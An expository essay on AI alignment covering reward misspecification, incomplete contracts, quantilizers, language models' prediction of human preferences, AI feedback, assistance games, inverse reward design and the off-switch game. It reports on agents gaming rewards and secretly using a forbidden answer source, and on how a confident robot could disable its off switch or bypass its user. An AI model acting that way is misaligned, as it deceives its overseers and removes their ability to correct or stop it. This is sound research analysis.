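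Game-playing agents have made this error with learned rewards. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Hand-written rewards have caused similar failures. A simulated boat drove in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a race, and a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for moving closer to its goal circled the goal without reaching it. These failures were easy to notice because the agents never finished. A similar failure by a therapist could be harder to notice, because people could mistake patients' repeated visits for a sign of popularity.

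### What fills the gaps between people

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. They call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete because the parties make mistakes, courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts nobody can verify, and thinking of every possibility takes time and money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this idea to AI in 2019. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain that AI designers also make mistakes, find some sources of value hard to measure and face high engineering costs.

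Incomplete contracts between people often work well because much of the agreement is unwritten. A human travel agent told to book the cheapest flight would probably call the client before buying a ticket with a 26-hour layover. She knows what a night in an airport is like, follows the customs of her trade and wants the client to hire her again. If they go to court, a judge may read into the contract a term that both would have taken for granted. The client can also renegotiate when something unexpected happens.

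An AI agent that optimises only the written instruction has none of this support. A longer instruction helps with the cases its writer thought of, but the omitted attributes are often those that seemed too obvious to mention. Someone also has to decide how to fill a gap when people's interests conflict. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), which also uses the economics of principals and agents, notes that judgements of alignment depend on whose values get priority and how people make trade-offs.

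### Updating the objective, limiting change and limiting optimisation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model renegotiation by letting the person stop the robot or give it a new proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person can react. In the worst case, she can do no better than switch it off at once.

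They therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources and gives up an omitted attribute only to increase the proxy. The person should then build the proxy from the attributes that gain the most value from an extra unit of resources. On the day with 1 hour of sightseeing and 9 of rest, that is sightseeing. The robot moves time from rest to sightseeing in small steps, and she checks the plan after each step and stops the robot when each activity has five hours.

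With more attributes, this method can stop short of the best plan. Suppose she has 2 hours each of sightseeing and rest and 6 hours of meals, values them all in the same way, and can put only one attribute in the proxy. She would like to move time from meals to the other two. But if she asks for more sightseeing, the agent may take the time from her rest, so she can't be sure the plan will improve. The method also requires the agent to work slowly enough for her to keep up and to let her change its objective without interfering.

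Their other reply is to forbid the robot to change the omitted attributes, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. If the traveller's day has 1 hour of sightseeing, 4 of rest and 5 unplanned, the agent can fill the unplanned hours with sightseeing, which raises the value from 1.39 to 3.18. If the day were already full, the agent could not add any. The robot also has to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate this by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that avoiding such effects reliably will remain hard. They prove that combining both replies leads to the best achievable state if the assumptions of both hold.

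A designer can instead limit how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information a designer can supply, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than a policy chosen without any information. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour, but the theorem doesn't give the right amount. In the traveller's table, the best stopping point is five hours, but the proxy keeps rising steadily after that.

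Cross and colleagues recommend exploring designs such as quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of the available actions instead of taking the top one. In the example with a million plans, a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses among the 10,000 highest-scoring plans, of which 100 are harmful. Its risk of choosing a harmful plan is therefore 1%, compared with 100% for the agent that takes the highest-scoring plan. In general, a quantilizer's risk is at most 1/q times that of choosing at random from all the available actions.

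This protection depends on q, which the designer has to set without knowing how many plans are harmful. With q = 0.01%, the quantilizer would choose among 100 plans, all of them harmful. The risk also accumulates, so at 1% per choice, 69 independent choices are more likely than not to include at least one harmful plan. And if good plans are so rare that even the top 1% are mostly useless, a quantilizer will be safe but of little help.

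All these methods would work better if designers could tell which attributes their proxy omits. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests representing the true objective by a family of proxies, each with its own data and standard of acceptable performance, and testing a system on proxies not used in its training. For example, a developer could train an AI travel agent on price and sightseeing, then test how much rest it leaves people. This test would reveal the failure of the agent in the table, but only if someone had thought to measure rest.

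## Do language models already know what people want?

Developers can ask a language model what they have forgotten to measure. A current model asked what makes a good day of sightseeing will mention rest without any hint, because so many people have written about sore feet. Training text contains evidence about people's preferences, including many that nobody would put in an instruction or a reward function. If models have learned enough from it, the main obstacle to making AI systems do what people want may now be getting them to act on what they know, rather than missing information.

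### The dispute over value misspecification

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI will be very hard to make safe. In his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a man asks a genie to get his mother out of a building. The genie might throw her out, because his wish specifies only her distance from the building's centre and leaves out her life and health.

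Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had made this kind of failure much less worrying, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good or bad and get answers nearly as reliable as an average person's. His argument depended on GPT-4 giving these answers openly as well as understanding people, since a system that understands people but lies or stays silent is no use as a guide to their values. He thought MIRI had treated building such a guide as a hard problem, and that its researchers should now be more optimistic. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

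Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because all of it has to get into the AI's goals, and the ability to predict those wishes doesn't put it there. His colleague Rob Bensinger wrote that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a readable value function an important part of the problem.

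Training a system to predict what people want is probably easier than training it to act on what they want. False beliefs about people lead to wrong predictions, so training corrects them. But a system that gives no weight to what hurts people can predict it as well as one that does, so training it to predict better won't change its goals.

Other commenters on Barnett's post argued about how much GPT-4 had simplified the task. One suggested that the complicated goal could be written as a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. Another replied that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, but nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others objected that a stranger on the phone lacks context and thinks slowly, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

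The objection is fair, but a model's rating of a plan is still a proxy for what people want, and an agent that always picks the highest-rated plan may pick one of the few that the model badly overrates. A model that is as reliable as an average person is good enough for answering questions, but may be far too unreliable to use as an optimiser's target.

A year later, Barnett restated his argument without relying on claims about what MIRI had believed. He said that language models understand what users mean by their instructions and usually carry them out that way. This makes the dispute easier to test, because it separates how well models predict what people want from whether they act on it.

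### How well models predict people's choices

A model can seem to predict preferences by repeating published survey results. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, avoided this by testing GPT-5.4 on a survey whose results weren't yet public. They showed Americans pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and asked which life they would want for themselves. The stories described work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 chose between the two lives in the same pairs, either immediately or after reasoning.

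The table converts their correlations into rates of agreement with a person's choice. The two rows marked "implied" follow from their statistical model, in which people answer at random 30% of the time and otherwise choose what they really prefer.

| Prediction of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% |
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 66% |
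| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% |
| What most people really prefer (implied) | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 74% |
| What this person really prefers (implied) | 85% |

GPT-5.4 predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does, but this is partly because its answers are less noisy, so comparing it with the majority is more informative. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identifies the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answers immediately and 92% when it reasons first. The margins of error are wide enough that the true figure could be 100%.

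Even perfect knowledge of the majority's preferences would leave a gap of 14 percentage points, between 71% and 85%, and closing it requires information about the individual. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk and long life. Neither improved the results meaningfully. The researchers suggest that the model may not have learned how preferences vary with circumstances, because much of its training text contains little information about who wrote it. They also acknowledge that their study can't establish whether a model reveals a particular person's preferences.

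Language models can predict fairly well what most Americans want in familiar matters, but they are much worse at predicting what a particular user wants. A model booking a flight can guess that most travellers would dislike a 26-hour layover, but not that this traveller might welcome it because her sister lives in the layover city.

### Groups that a model gets wrong

A high average score can also hide consistent errors about a minority. If 80% of people prefer one option, a model that always predicts that option scores 80% but is wrong about everyone in the other 20%.

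Several studies have looked for such errors by asking models to answer as people from different countries would. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers with survey results on six dimensions of culture, such as individualism. The models' answers varied little between countries, fell near the middle of almost every scale, and differed markedly from the survey results. Such a model will be most wrong about countries whose people are furthest from the middle. Using a language associated with the country typically helped.

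In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned whether such tests measure anything stable. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers varied between countries with a standard deviation of 0.114. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A researcher who tried only one format could easily conclude that a model was closer to one country's opinions than another's when a different format would have given the opposite result.

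The models' choices in a simulated hiring task were also unstable. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into pairs expressing opposite cultural values, and the models rated the letters. Asking a model to explain itself before rating significantly changed its preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing its role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach, although there is no obvious reason for these roles to judge the letters differently.

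Khan and colleagues also tried to make the models answer like people from each of 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average 6.1 times the gap between different countries' answers. When an automatic method optimised the prompt using example answers, the ratio fell to 1.9, so people from another country would still have been a better guide than the model. Part of the gap between models and people may come from comparing a model's single choice with a country's average answer, which tends to be less extreme. The improvement with examples suggests that some of the failure came from missing information or poor prompting.

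In a well-known result, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues reproduced this pattern for 11 countries with a four-point scale that forced the model to favour one side. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison. This casts doubt on the claim that GPT-4o had a settled ranking of nationalities, but it doesn't prove that the model was impartial. It may have learned that neutrality is the expected answer, and some decisions, such as where to send a single ambulance, have no neutral option.

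Khan and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and they say their results don't invalidate all such evaluations. People's answers also depend on wording. But before developers substitute a model's judgement for people's, they need to know that the model will give the same judgement when someone rephrases the question.

### What people leave out of writing

Text is a selective record of what people want. Suppose 1,000 passengers have a nine-hour layover, which 900 find tolerable and 100 find miserable. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second write a review, there will be 9 calm reviews and 20 angry ones. A model that treats the reviews as representative will estimate that 69% of passengers were miserable, when only 10% were.

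Habits are under-represented for a similar reason. People rarely write down which chair they always sit in or how long they like a silence to last, and they may notice such a preference only when somebody violates it. Private circumstances, such as a debt or an illness in the family, are missing too. Some people write very little, including young children and many speakers of languages with few written records. A model learns about them mostly from what others have written, which may describe what their relatives, doctors or governments want for them.

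What people write can also differ from what they do. Julia Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) reviews research on this gap dating back to the 1930s. A person may praise cheap, slow travel and then book the fast train. Behaviour isn't always better evidence of what people want, because they act under constraints and give in to temptation. Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that writing may sometimes reveal more about what people want from life than their behaviour does. Novelists and obituary writers, for example, consider whole lives, which a single purchase can't reflect.

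People may want a powerful AI to accept correction and to limit its effects on the world. In his comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky argued that these values are also missing from the training text, because humans don't have them. Another commenter replied that people do discuss these ideas, so models can learn them. Both can be right, because a model can learn a definition of accepting correction from a few essays, but there will be far fewer examples in the text of how that works in ordinary situations than there are for politeness.

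### Letting a model judge

Developers already use what models have learned about people to train other models. Even ordinary RLHF does this to some extent, because developers usually build the reward model from a language model trained on large amounts of text. People's comparisons of responses then adjust what that model has already learned.

With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons. A developer writes a principle, such as "An answer should not help anyone commit a crime." The model being trained produces two answers to a question, and a judging model chooses the one that better fits the principle. The developer collects many such choices and then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF. Anthropic introduced an early version in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. In that version, the judging model compared answers for harmlessness, while people still compared them for helpfulness.

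This is much cheaper than paying annotators, and it makes the standard easier to inspect, because people can read a written principle and object to it, which they can't do when the standard is implicit in 100,000 comparisons. People still have to choose the principles and check the judge's work. Li cites a 2024 study by Bergman and colleagues in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States came up with rules for AI that differed from developers' rules. Even a judge that applied the developers' rules perfectly would reproduce that difference across its comparisons.

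The judge also has to interpret the principles, such as by deciding what counts as helping or as a crime, and training can copy its errors into the new model. In the life-story experiment, the order of the stories affected GPT-5.4's answers. When it answered immediately, this effect was about five times as strong as in people and went in the opposite direction. Once developers know to look for such an effect, they can cancel it out by showing each pair in both orders.

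Errors in how a judge weighs one good against another are harder to notice, because the judge can still do well on the usual measure, agreement with people's choices. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it agreed with people slightly more often, but it valued a longer life, relative to income, about 2.3 times as highly as they did. An AI financial adviser trained on its verdicts might urge clients to give up too much income for their health.

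Asking the same judge repeatedly won't remove errors like these. If three people each make independent mistakes 25% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong only 16% of the time. But GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in about 94% of repeated choices after reasoning, so a second or third verdict from it adds little. Adding a different model as a judge helps only where the two models make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may make many of the same ones.

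### Knowing a limit and respecting it

Training on human judgements might not make a model pursue what people want, even if the model understands it perfectly. *What Values May an AI Learn?* explains why with a simplified chatbot. One component, the critic, learns to predict how people will reward each answer, and the chatbot gives answers that the critic scores highly. The critic could learn to favour answers that the system believes are true, or answers that the user believes are true. Training favours the second rule, which is about as simple as the first but predicts reward better because it stays accurate when the user is mistaken.

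In this example, knowing more about people makes the problem worse, because the system needs a good model of the user's beliefs to tell her what she already thinks. The essay acknowledges that its critic starts from nothing, while current language models start by imitating human reasoning, which probably helps explain why they mostly behave well. It warns that further reinforcement learning may weaken the influence of that imitation.

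In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith puts more weight on that starting point. He agrees that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it. But he argues that language models learn such concepts before developers shape their goals, which makes the goals more likely to involve those concepts. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't give humans the goal of spreading their genes, because humans had no concept of it until recently. Carlsmith also objects to treating every case of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard while ignoring the many cases of good behaviour. He wrote this shortly before joining Anthropic, but was speaking for himself.

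A model's behaviour can help show whether it didn't know what the user wanted or knew and disregarded it. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to spend no more than $1,200, and it buys a ticket for $1,150 with a $90 baggage fee. If the agent thought the limit covered only the fare, it lacked information, and a clearer instruction would have helped. If it knew the total was over the limit and bought the ticket anyway, the instruction wasn't the problem. The agent may also have lost track of the limit during a long task. Asking the agent afterwards gives only weak evidence, because it may invent a reason. A better test is to ask a fresh copy of the model, before it acts, whether the purchase would be allowed.

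The search agents that learned to use a forbidden source of answers come close to a clear case of disregard. They almost never used it until they were trained with rewards only for correct answers, so they were able to follow the rule, and the training gave them a reason to break it. Penalties for confirmed deception made them stop, and this required no new information about what people wanted. The models were small and cheating led directly to the reward, so the results don't show how often larger models would do the same.

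Other cases are harder to classify because instructions often don't state the full scope of a task. For example, permission to fix a program may or may not include permission to restart the server it runs on. A model that guesses wrong has misunderstood its instructions, and better information about what people want would help prevent that. It would not help with a model that restarts the server after being told not to, because that model has disregarded its instructions.

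Barnett claims only that models usually do what users mean, which is compatible with both kinds of failure. In a comment on Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but said the question had always been whether powerful systems would do so robustly. By this he meant that they wouldn't also care about conflicting things, that their values would carry over correctly to new situations, and that those values would hold up under much stronger optimisation. The search agents failed the last of these tests after a single round of training.

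Carlsmith thinks an AI system may not need a complete and accurate set of human values to be safe. An agent that reliably refuses to deceive people or take power from them could be safe even if its other motives were strange, much as an image classifier can be useful despite making mistakes that no human would. Such an agent would need to know less about people, but its safety would depend entirely on it respecting those few limits. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky that this could work, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on it with systems smarter than humans.

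## Does it help if the system knows that its information is incomplete?

Carlsmith hopes for an agent that respects a few limits whatever its other goals. Other researchers have tried to give machines a reason to accept correction. They propose an agent that aims only to get a person what she wants and knows that it hasn't fully worked out what that is. A booking agent of this kind would treat a traveller's instruction to buy the cheapest flight as a clue to her wishes, and any attempt she made to stop the purchase as another clue.

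### A shared objective that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a person and a machine, which researchers now call an assistance game. The person knows her reward function, while the machine starts with a set of candidates and a probability for each. Each player sees what the other does, and both receive the person's reward. The machine therefore gains by learning what she wants, and she gains by teaching it, although the reward function has no term for either.

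In ordinary reward learning, a system first fits a reward function to the evidence and then maximises it as if it were correct. In an assistance game, the machine's aim stays the same and only its beliefs about the person change. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. The machine also keeps learning while it acts, so it can put off a decision until it knows more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Shah and colleagues that assistance games are better than RLHF because a single policy covers both learning and acting.

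The person also behaves differently when she knows that a machine is learning from her. Suppose she makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, without further guidance. Each paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and each staple 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would infer from two staples that she strongly prefers them, and it would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

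A demonstration by someone who acts as if the robot weren't there is not always the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In one case with two rewarding areas, an expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who was trying to teach visited both areas. Across the 500 reward functions, the robot's regret was lower after the teaching demonstrations.

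Teaching requires both sides to understand the signals in the same way. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell studies a case in which the person uses her actions purely as a code. The pair can do as well as possible if the robot decodes her actions correctly, and arbitrarily badly if it doesn't.

### A written objective as evidence

A designer who writes down a reward function is also giving evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a system should interpret the function in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. They assume that

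P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in the training environment)

A designer is therefore likely to write an objective that works well where she tests it, but the formula promises nothing about other places.

Suppose a developer tests a booking agent only on direct flights and gives it an objective that counts only price. An objective that also added $20 for every hour of layover would have led to the same bookings in those tests, so the agent should remain as unsure about layovers as it was before it saw the objective. If the tests had included long layovers and the developer had still left them out of the objective, the agent could reasonably conclude that they don't matter much.

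Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also contains 5% lava, which Alice forgot to mention. A robot that takes her objective literally may drive straight through the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design infers that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training. It then plans for the worst of the reward functions that remain plausible, so it avoids the lava.

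The method also helped in a harder version, where the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each square. When the designer scored these numbers directly, results were similar to the easy version's. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels using only reward functions that were weighted sums of the 50 numbers. In another test, two sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one of them. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

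### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason. In the game, a robot considering an action can act without consulting a person, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

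Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which but the robot doesn't. If she makes the wrong decision at a rate of e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

| Robot's choice | She never errs | She errs 20% of the time | She errs 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
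| Wait for her decision | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The robot does better by waiting than by acting as long as the human errs less than 40% of the time. It gets the same reward as she does, and she prevents the bad outcomes, so it isn't obeying a rule or sacrificing anything by waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because her decision depends on what the action is worth. If lightning switched the robot off half the time instead, waiting would be worth only 1. The result goes further than an earlier approach by Soares and colleagues, who adjusted an agent's objective so that it would let people switch it off. At best, that made the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself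 off.

The paper also gives a formula for people who make mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is how much, on average, each extra unit of value raises the chance that she lets the robot act, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of listening to her. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler's decisions have little to do with safety.

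### When the robot becomes confident

If the robot in the example thinks the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). The robot therefore defers only if the person's error rate, e, is less than its own chance of being wrong, 1 − p. If it is 99% confident, it will bypass someone who errs 2% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise notes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain about what a person wants and knows that she is irrational.

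If the robot's confidence is justified, bypassing her benefits her on average. If it isn't, she loses control when she most needs it. Trying to switch the robot off doesn't help, because the robot expected her to make some mistakes and treats the attempt as one of them.

The robot may also be able to find out what she wants without giving her a say. Suppose she errs 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 5. The robot could disable its switch, study her emails and past choices until it has only a 1% chance of misjudging the action, and then decide for itself, which is worth 6 − 0.1 = 5.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their model excludes it by making her decision the robot's only source of information.

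Researchers call the general problem "fully updated deference". Once the robot has learned everything it expects to learn from the human, her objections no longer give it a reason to stop. This is true even if the robot is still uncertain, because it will do whatever is best on average given what it believes.

A permanently unsure robot would stay deferential but be much less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot is most useful to people when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, and that forcing it to be more uncertain reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from. They conclude that designers should represent the uncertainty accurately. A robot whose uncertainty was accurate would bypass people only when it was more reliable than they were, and defenders of this approach can reasonably say that people should want that. But people would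 have to trust that the robot's uncertainty was accurate, and the off switch is supposed to protect them if it isn't.

### When the truth is not among the candidates

A robot can weigh the evidence correctly and still be overconfident if none of its candidate reward functions is right. Suppose a booking agent assumes that a traveller cares only about price and waiting time. It considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, a certain ticket is better than no ticket by 3, and under the second, by 5. She stops the purchase because the route passes through a country she can't safely enter. With β = 1, the agent expects her to stop the purchase by mistake 4.7% of the time under the first hypothesis and 0.7% under the second, so it becomes 88% confident in the first. But the ticket is a good buy under both hypotheses, so the agent will conclude that she is making a mistake however often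 she stops the purchase.

Hadfield-Menell proves a related result about a robot that follows a person's orders. If the robot's model of the person's preferences leaves out something they care about, there is some chance that it will take a worse action than it could have, no matter how long it learns.

A designer can reduce this risk by reserving some probability that the model is missing something. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the ticket is better than buying nothing by 5, but leaves a 1% chance that some unknown factor makes it worse by 5. If she stops the purchase once, that 1% rises to 60%. The agent still doesn't know what is wrong, but it now has good reason not to buy the ticket.

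Such a reserve is harder to build into a model of more complicated preferences. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the Lavaland work, explains that the true reward function can be one the designer couldn't have written down, as long as the system gives it some initial probability and can update that probability. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include something close to the true reward function. If the robot in Lavaland described terrain by amounts of red, green and blue and could only score it with a weighted sum of the three, probably none of its candidates would represent Alice's wishes well.

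### When each side knows something the other does not

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues remove this assumption. In their example, a woman wants to delete some files and has version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Her AI assistant has code that works on only one version. She knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which version its code works on. All four combinations are equally likely.

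| Her system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she can't tell from the question which kind of code it has. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she says no. With version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she says yes. The average over both cases is 1.

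The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Their average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other strategy does better. The person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goals, yet she is better off on average when it sometimes acts without asking her.

Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a similar case with three versions of the operating system. If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. If she can see the whole number, it asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average value rises from 1 to 1.33.

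Good enough communication solves the problem. If the assistant can tell her which kind of code it has, she can make every decision correctly, for an average of 2, and the assistant can always defer. But partial communication can make the assistant defer less. For any limit on the number of different messages it can send, there is a case where allowing one more message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. This limit matters because a powerful system may know far more than it can explain.

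People may also fail to draw inferences from the assistant's behaviour. In the files example, the user should infer that the code is modern when the assistant asks a question. If she makes decisions without such inferences, giving her more information can lead to worse results, so the assistant may have an incentive to keep her less informed.

Misheard answers cause a similar problem. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice answers correctly, the average is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if there is a chance m that Rob hears yes as no or no as yes, asking is worth 40.5 − 41m. Rob will therefore book without asking if m is above about 1.2%.

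### Acting on all the rewards that fit

A system often has to act before it can identify the true reward function, since several may fit the same evidence. If it can't learn more before it acts, maximising the expected reward leads to the same behaviour as maximising the average of the candidate reward functions, so its uncertainty has no further effect.

Suppose a booking agent is choosing between the traveller's two tickets to Washington, but doesn't know whether she counts each hour of waiting as an extra $20 or doesn't mind waiting at all.

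| Ticket | Cost if she doesn't mind waiting | Cost if she minds | Most she could lose by not getting the other ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26-hour layover | $950 | $1,470 | $310 |
| 3-hour layover | $1,100 | $1,160 | $150 |

An agent that minimises the average cost will book the long layover if it thinks there is less than a 33% chance that she minds. An agent that plans for the worst case will always book the short one. If there is only a 1% chance that she minds, this caution costs her about $145 per trip on average.

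Planning for the worst case also requires a baseline. Her choices would be the same if every ticket cost her an extra $1,000 in the case where she doesn't mind waiting, but that case would then look like the worst one, and the agent would book the long layover. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem in Lavaland. In their preliminary tests, measuring rewards relative to the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best. The agent could also compare each ticket with the best one available in each case, as in the last column, so that anything added to both tickets cancels out.

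*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this into a general method. The method considers all the reward functions that fit the evidence and chooses the option whose greatest possible loss is smallest. It also shows how large the error could be, whereas Skalse and colleagues' test shows only whether the evidence guarantees a correct result. A developer can then decide whether to accept that error or collect more evidence.

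The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much more a person values one policy than another. It finds the highest and lowest differences consistent with the evidence and returns the midpoint. In a small simulated example, Alice cares about the objects that an agent passes on a road. The algorithm receives one demonstration and five comparisons, which leave a range of possible differences from −0.62 to 1.02. It returns 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. A system that chose an arbitrary reward function consistent with the evidence could be wrong by up to 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the evidence doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers.

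Lazzati and Metelli prove that the amount of data and computation Rob-ReL needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm covers only some kinds of evidence and some uses of a reward function, and its guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among those the algorithm considers.

Caution can also make a system miss something new and good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. It could ask a person about the gold, but some cautious robots would not ask. In the off-switch game, a person who sometimes errs could approve an action worth −10, whereas switching off is always worth 0. A robot that considers only the worst outcome will therefore switch itself off instead of asking, even though asking is worth more on average. Switching off is harmless when doing nothing is safe, but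 it can be dangerous when the robot is driving a car.

Neth points out that only some decision rules guarantee that learning is worthwhile. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid information because it could mislead them, and so may agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. Even an agent that maximises expected utility may refuse free information if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth thinks that advanced agents would have this doubt, because exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction.

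One reply is that designers could avoid these decision rules. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but sees a drawback, because many people are cautious about risk and may want their agents to be cautious too. Doubts about updating are harder to prevent through design. However, Neth shows only that an agent would refuse to learn in some situations, not that such situations are common.

### How far the methods have been scaled

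Assistance games are difficult to solve because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn as well as everything it might do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this easier by proving that the machine needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about the reward function. Even so, their navigation experiments used reward functions with at most ten features. Inverse reward design was similarly limited because each inference required explicitly solving a planning problem.

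In the talk *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, Brown (2025) described a faster method for inferring a probability distribution over reward functions when a system learns from images. It takes minutes, whereas earlier methods would have taken days, and it needs only a few human comparisons. Brown's group also developed an algorithm that hedges across several inferred reward functions instead of trying to identify the right one.

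*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) applied assistance games to a Minecraft building task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a player without being told what the player wants to build, and in a study with human players it reduced the number of actions they needed. The task has far more possible goals than the paperclips and staples example, but each is still an arrangement of blocks, so the designers could be confident that the true goal was among the candidates. Nobody has a comparable list of what people might want from a general assistant.

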